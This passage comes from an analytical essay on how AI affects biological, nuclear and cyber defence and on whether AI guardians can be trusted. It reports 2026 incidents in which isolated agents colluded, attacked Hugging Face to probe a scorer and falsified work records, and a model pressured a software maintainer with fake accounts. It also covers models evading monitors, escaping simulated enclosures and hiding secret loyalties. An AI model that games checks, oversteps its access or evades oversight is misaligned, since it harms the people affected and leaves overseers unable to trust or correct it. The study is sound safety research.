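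The most detailed estimates of the danger come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, which summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts and 22 top forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various developments in AI would change it. The last column below converts each estimate to a ten-year risk, assuming the annual risk stays the same.

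| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% | 4% |

The safeguards remove almost nine-tenths of the added risk, but they are demanding. AI companies would have to keep their most advanced models private and make the models' refusals hard to bypass. Major economies would also have to require synthetic DNA companies to screen customers and orders. If openly available models keep improving, the restrictions on AI may not remain effective for long, and DNA companies would have to stop more of the attempts.

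Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, that would mean the risk was already five times the baseline.

A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. About 6.6 per cent of the internet group finished all three tasks, against 5.2 per cent of the AI group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forecasters had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish.

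After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. (Their definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.) They said they would raise the estimate to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful.

The trial suggests that being able to answer virology questions is very different from being able to do the work. But only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested beginners, and AI may help trained scientists more. Practical skill may also become less of an obstacle as laboratory work is increasingly automated. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes AI tools as components of that automated work.

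### Designing a vaccine is the quick part

AI can help defenders notice an outbreak sooner by searching genetic data for anything unusual. If infections double every four days, an outbreak caught 20 days earlier has one thirty-second as many cases. Health workers might then be able to trace every patient, and schools could stay open. But AI can only search the samples that people collect, and many countries collect few.

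Screening DNA orders is the biological defence most like computer security, because it is done by software. In October 2025, researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs missed some dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Suppliers updated their programs, which then caught about 97 per cent of the redesigns most likely to work. This is encouraging because companies can install updates quickly, but screening will need regular updates as AI improves, and each may leave gaps.

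Vaccines are much slower. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only two days. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid vaccine.

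AI can help with the other steps as well, but less.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the outbreak | Searching genetic data and hospital records | Collecting samples in enough places |
| Designing a vaccine | Most of the work | Checking that it works in living cells and animals |
| Testing it on people | Choosing doses, analysing results | Recruiting volunteers, waiting for immunity and side effects |
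| Making it | Planning production, spotting faults | Building factories, obtaining ingredients |
| Distributing it | Predicting where people need it | Transport, nurses, persuading people to accept it |

Scientists can do some of the slow work before an outbreak by testing vaccines against each of the main virus families, so that a vaccine for a new member of a family needs only a small change. AI could be most useful here, because it could produce many good candidates and predict which ones deserve an expensive trial. Governments would then have to pay for trials of vaccines that might never be needed.

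Masks, air filters and germ-killing lamps work against many pathogens, so they can protect people before a vaccine is ready. But factories still have to make them and people have to install them, so an AI's design for a cheaper filter protects nobody until that happens. In the meantime, faster progress in biology could help attackers more than defenders, which supports Dickens's argument against hurrying.

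### Nuclear forces that survive by hiding

No country has a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, so the main protection is deterrence. Deterrence depends on hiding enough weapons to survive a surprise attack, as in Bostrom's example of Cold War submarines. AI could help an enemy find weapons hidden at sea or on trucks by combining satellite images, radar and underwater sound faster than human analysts can.

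Small improvements in tracking might matter little until tracking is almost perfect. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A first strike on a country's nuclear launchers would be madness if it were 90 per cent effective, but a reckless leader might consider it at 99.9 per cent. Reaching that level would be very hard, because the attacker would have to strike every launcher at nearly the same moment and could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender can also use AI to hide its launchers, for instance by planning unpredictable routes and making better decoys. Small arsenals are more exposed. Britain and France each have four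 nuclear missile submarines and may have only one at sea, so an enemy that tracked it could threaten the entire force on patrol.

Missile defence could make the problem worse by making it more attractive to strike first, even though it looks purely defensive. A country with 40 interceptors, each with a 90 per cent chance of success, would be almost defenceless against 1,000 missiles. But if a surprise attack had left the enemy with only ten, the country could fire four interceptors at each one, and the chance of even a single missile getting through would be about 0.1 per cent. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised this danger in 1972, when they signed a treaty limiting such systems. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

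The forum essay *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* uses missile defence to criticise plans such as Buterin's that rely on speeding up defensive technology. It argues that a technology's effect depends mostly on relations between governments, and that "peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation". It makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, which is reasonable because an air filter in one country doesn't threaten another. The criticism is much stronger for nuclear weapons, where almost anything that protects one side can frighten the other.

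A government that merely suspects a rival's AI can find its weapons may build more warheads, let junior officers launch them, or plan to fire as soon as its sensors indicate an attack.

The last of these responses makes false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report false. The likely cause was sunlight reflecting off clouds. An AI could compare many sensors at once and reject more errors like this one.

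But even a much better warning system would be wrong most of the time it raised an alarm, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in 1,000 per year, and the system always detects one but also raises a false alarm once a decade. Only about 1 per cent of its alarms are then real. If AI cuts false alarms to one a century, about 9 per cent are real. Leaders might trust the improved system far more than its accuracy justifies. The AI would also have had no real attacks to learn from. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This helps only if those people have the time and confidence to question the system's alarms.

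AI could also help check that countries keep to limits on their weapons. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed up to 18 inspections a year on each side's territory, but it expired in February 2026. AI could continuously monitor satellite images of every known base and detect new missile silos while they are still being dug.

Unfortunately, a system that tracks launchers for inspectors could also help plan an attack. Inspectors need to know how many launchers a country has, but the system could also show where they are right now, which is what an attacker needs to know. A joint system could publish totals and withhold or delay locations, but each government would have to believe that its rival wasn't keeping a version for itself that showed locations sooner. For weapons on trucks and submarines, governments might do better to rely on inspections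 that both sides arrange, and to accept limits on how closely they track each other.

### Copying, building and agreeing

The prospects for defence seem best in computer security and worst in nuclear weapons. But each of the three fields has some defences that people can copy immediately, some that they have to build, and some that need a rival's consent.

| How the defence spreads | Computers | Biology | Nuclear weapons |
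|---|---|---|---|
| By copying | Repairs and proofs | Updates to DNA screening | Better analysis of warning signals |
| By building | Replacing old equipment that nobody can update | Vaccines, masks and air filters | Submarines that are harder to find |
| With a rival's consent | Promises not to attack hospitals or power grids | Inspections of laboratories | Limits on missiles and tracking |

AI will probably help soonest with defences that people can copy, because it makes them cheap to produce. But people can be slow to install even these defences, as the thousands of unrepaired flaws that Anthropic found suggest.

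The best use of AI for defences that people have to build may be to make them cheap enough for governments to buy before an emergency. AI that can run factories and laboratories would help more than AI that only designs things, but it would also help attackers with practical work.

When a defence needs a rival's agreement, faster invention can do harm if it gives one side a lead that the other fears. Governments can take some nuclear precautions without a rival's agreement. For example, a country with well-hidden submarines can decide never to launch nuclear missiles on a warning alone, which gives its leaders time to find out whether the warning is false.

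## Whether the AI and those who control it can be trusted

A country that relies on an AI for protection has to trust both the AI and the people who give it orders, whereas it can hide its submarines without trusting anyone. An AI able to stop terrorists, armies and rival AIs could do enormous harm if it or its owners turned on the people it was meant to protect.

### What a guide needs besides ability

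Several of the conditions in Bernard's work for Rethink Priorities concern trust: the AI must be aligned and stay aligned, hold off misaligned rivals, and never come under the control of bad actors.

Keeping an AI aligned is hard because developers keep replacing their models. Suppose a new version takes over every year, with a 99.9 per cent chance of being as trustworthy as the last. The chance that at least one version fails within a century is about 10 per cent. Keeping that chance to 0.01 per cent, the post-peril risk in Thorstad's most favourable case, would require a failure rate of about one in a million per replacement, and nobody can test a model that well. The requirement is much looser if people can notice a bad version and withdraw it, so the ability to correct an AI matters at least as much as making it trustworthy in the first place.

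According to Rethink Priorities, an AI could lose its alignment if outsiders tamper with it or if its goals drift away from those of humanity at the time. Staying aligned in this sense means adapting as humanity's goals change. Slavery was legal in much of the world in 1826, and an AI that had faithfully preserved the values of that year's governments would be dangerous today. But an AI that adapts to changing values gives people a reason to manipulate those values.

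Keeping bad actors from controlling AI is a separate problem, because an obedient AI serves whoever commands it. Bernard's list of bad actors includes both terrorists and people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without adding to it. An AI with good values might refuse to help a tyrant, but it might also refuse to let a legitimate government correct it if it were convinced that the government was mistaken. Developers therefore have to choose how far an AI should obey and how far it should judge for itself, and any choice leaves some danger.

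### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a test of hacking skill that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and much of the discussion was about how to cheat. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

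The agents were well organised. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work, because they expected the scorer to read those records. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. It believes OpenAI had never built the check the agents were trying to fool.

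Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation covered just over a week in July, and the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which were often unreliable themselves, for much of the reading.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discovered another incident that month, during its own tests of hacking ability. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in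 nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off its usual safeguards against hacking.

Mythos 5 had written that the maintainer was part of the simulation, so the attack might have been an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a harmless simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model usually agreed, when they asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person, but it attacked every time they let it carry on with the task. It still attacked in three runs out of 25 when the notes included an explicit instruction not to.

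The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". All the clearly bad arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which let the model continue its task. This fault is worrying in an adviser as well as in an agent. A government could ask such a system whether a plan was acceptable and get a sensible answer, and the system could then do the opposite.

### Signs of improvement

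Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
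| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because it mainly cited practical obstacles as its reason for stopping. A more capable model might have got past those obstacles, and OpenAI's two later models attacked more often.

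Anthropic has somewhat better evidence of progress from its study of four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that should have had no internet access. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This comparison has the same weakness, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. But the company also found that more alignment training made models' reasoning less biased on a test they had not trained on, which suggests that developers can deliberately reduce the fault.

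The company searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious as those four. It found no sign in the four cases of goals beyond the assigned task or attempts to evade oversight. UK AISI tested two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and neither spontaneously tried to sabotage AI safety research, which is encouraging for Carlsmith's plan to use AI for such research. However, Mythos Preview was about twice as likely as an older model to continue sabotage already under way, and the institute could not rule out that the models behaved well because they suspected a test.

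### Oversight is getting harder

Developers can tolerate some misbehaviour if they reliably catch it. Much of their monitoring depends on reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

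A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematical problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models had managed only six-minute problems. It also describes an experiment in which researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, against less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and the institute still considers monitoring useful.

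The developers report the same trend. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes OpenAI on "a substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning. Google DeepMind found its newest model harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its written reasoning remained legible and informative.

Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found in testing that a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious of its four incidents, because Mythos 5's argument that nothing was real misled the monitor too. The company's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

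### What this implies for stronger AI

None of these incidents shows that a superintelligence would try to seize power. The agents were trying to pass a test, and they were working on hacking tasks, mostly without the safeguards used in released products. A more capable AI might also understand better what people want from it.

But the conditions that produced the misconduct resemble those of a guardian's job. A guardian would spend long periods on difficult tasks, some of them impossible, with wide access to other people's systems and permission to use force. Its overseers would also need a way to measure its success. If they judged it by how few illegal weapons laboratories its inspections found, it could improve its score by interfering with the inspections. OpenAI's agents put most of their effort into that kind of solution.

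The incidents also show that good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Even if models behaved the same way in and out of tests, 300 runs without an attack would be compatible with a true attack rate of 1 per cent, which would be far too high for a system that made thousands of important decisions a day. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. That it might be the last is a guess, but a more capable group of agents could have been much harder to notice.

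### How protection can turn into domination

Suppose that researchers solve all of this and the AI does exactly what its owners ask. The danger then comes from the owners.

Bostrom's remedies for a vulnerable world could protect people, but they could also be used to dominate them. Stopping every individual who might use an easy method of mass destruction would require everyone to wear a recording device all the time, as he imagines. This wouldn't stop governments with a strong incentive to attack each other, so he also considers global governance strong enough to restrain any state. He doesn't claim that the world should adopt these measures, since they carry serious dangers of their own, including despotism. He calls even a system that a government builds for emergencies and leaves switched off "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later ruler could switch it on.

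The technical difference between the good and bad uses is small. A system that finds five people meeting to plan a biological attack needs only new instructions to find a group planning a labor strike or an election campaign.

Anyone seizing power has usually needed many soldiers to obey and officials to keep working, and any of them could refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing these people's work. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could give its models a secret loyalty, which might remain hidden while armies and ministries came to depend on them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, develop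 weapons and break into computers, while everyone else had something much weaker.

A secret loyalty is especially troubling because a model that helps build its successors could pass the loyalty on to them, just as Ord fears a misaligned model would pass on its goals. Eventually no human engineer would have to take part in the plot. Auditors would have to find a loyalty that a skilled person had hidden, in models whose reasoning is getting harder to read.

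### Ways to keep power in check

One reply is to design surveillance that reveals very little. Bostrom himself suggests letting officials see only the information they need for a legitimate purpose, with names and faces removed wherever possible. An AI arms inspector that reports only whether a country is complying would work this way. But limiting what officials see wouldn't stop a government from changing what the AI looks for, so someone outside the government would need to inspect and approve every change.

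This leads to proposals to divide control, so that no person or office can use the system alone. Bostrom suggests requiring permission from several independent parties, and Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy AI from several suppliers and to ensure that nobody can direct enough of it to carry out a coup. Dividing control makes abuse harder, but it can also make protection slower. Suppose each of three bodies has a 10 per cent chance of being taken over by plotters and, separately, a 10 per cent chance of failing to approve an urgent action in time.

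| Who must agree | Chance that plotters control the system | Chance that it fails to act in time |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27% |

In this example, requiring two of the three bodies to agree makes both abuse and failure to act in an emergency less likely than relying on one body. Requiring all three makes abuse very unlikely but leaves the world unprotected in more than a quarter of emergencies. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently. If all three relied on the same AI model and it had a secret loyalty, dividing control among them would not protect against abuse.

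Wide access to AI would reduce any small group's advantage. If parliaments, courts, journalists and opposition parties had systems nearly as good as the government's, they could detect a plot and organise against it. But giving everyone the most capable AI would also give it to the doomsday cults that worry Nielsen. A reasonable compromise is to share the abilities that help people check on the powerful, such as auditing budgets and inspecting software, while restricting help with weapons.

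Legal limits can also help if they apply to the AI as well as to its users. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, much as soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly illegal orders. They also want laws on how governments may use AI, and audits for secret loyalties. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that AI must not become more capable in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise it, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. A ruler who already controls the police may ignore all these rules, so the rules have to be in force before anyone has an overwhelming advantage.

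### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

Some people would let AI govern rather than only use it as a tool of government. In November 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies argued publicly about this. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Mills also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

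Anthropic's rivals took the opposing view. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Meta's Alexandr Wang warned against a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control".

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning.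 Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic said that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and Axios stood by its report on AI and free will.

None of these executives publicly defended rule by AI. The employees' reported view has a serious argument behind it and deserves a better hearing than it got. If an AI made fairer and more reliable decisions than any government, more people would die if humans stayed in charge. But people would need to know that the AI was better and have some remedy if it later became worse, and the evidence from 2026 provides neither.

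Amodei's distinction is sensible, but it blurs as tasks become more important. An AI that runs a country's missile defence is completing a task, just like one that drives a car, but it may decide which city to protect. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, offer a more useful test, which is whether people could still take the power back. On their account, delegation leads to permanent disempowerment only if people lose every realistic means of reversing it. A parliament might keep the legal right to switch off the AI that ran the country's hospitals and power stations, but that right would be of little use if nobody remembered how to run them without it.

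The American and Chinese governments have also endorsed human control. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, and China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Like the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, even a written promise would mean little if people had no time to question the AI.

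### What safety costs

Almost every way of making an AI safer also limits what it can do, and Rethink Priorities warns that this may make it less able to deal with other dangers. Cutting off an AI's internet access prevents it from attacking other people's software, but also from watching for new diseases in real time. Developers who require their models to write down all their reasoning may have to reject designs that think faster without doing so.

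How far to restrict a powerful AI for safety depends on how dangerous the world is otherwise. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unrestricted AI would remove 90 per cent of all other existential risk but had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself. A restricted version would remove only half of the other risk but had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The restricted version would be the safer choice if the other risk were low, but the unrestricted one would be safer if it were high enough.

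| Other existential risk | Total risk with no AI | With the restricted AI | With the powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (roughly Ord's estimate without AI) | 7% | 4.5% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.9% | 11.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 25.8% | 14.5% |

On Ord's estimate, the powerful AI is worse than having no AI, and the restricted one is clearly better than having none. Someone who expects a 50 per cent chance of disaster without AI would choose the powerful AI.

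The restrictions hinder an AI that invents or advises much less than one that acts as a guardian. An AI that designs air filters can work offline, but one that had to stop an attack within seconds couldn't wait for two out of three committees to vote.
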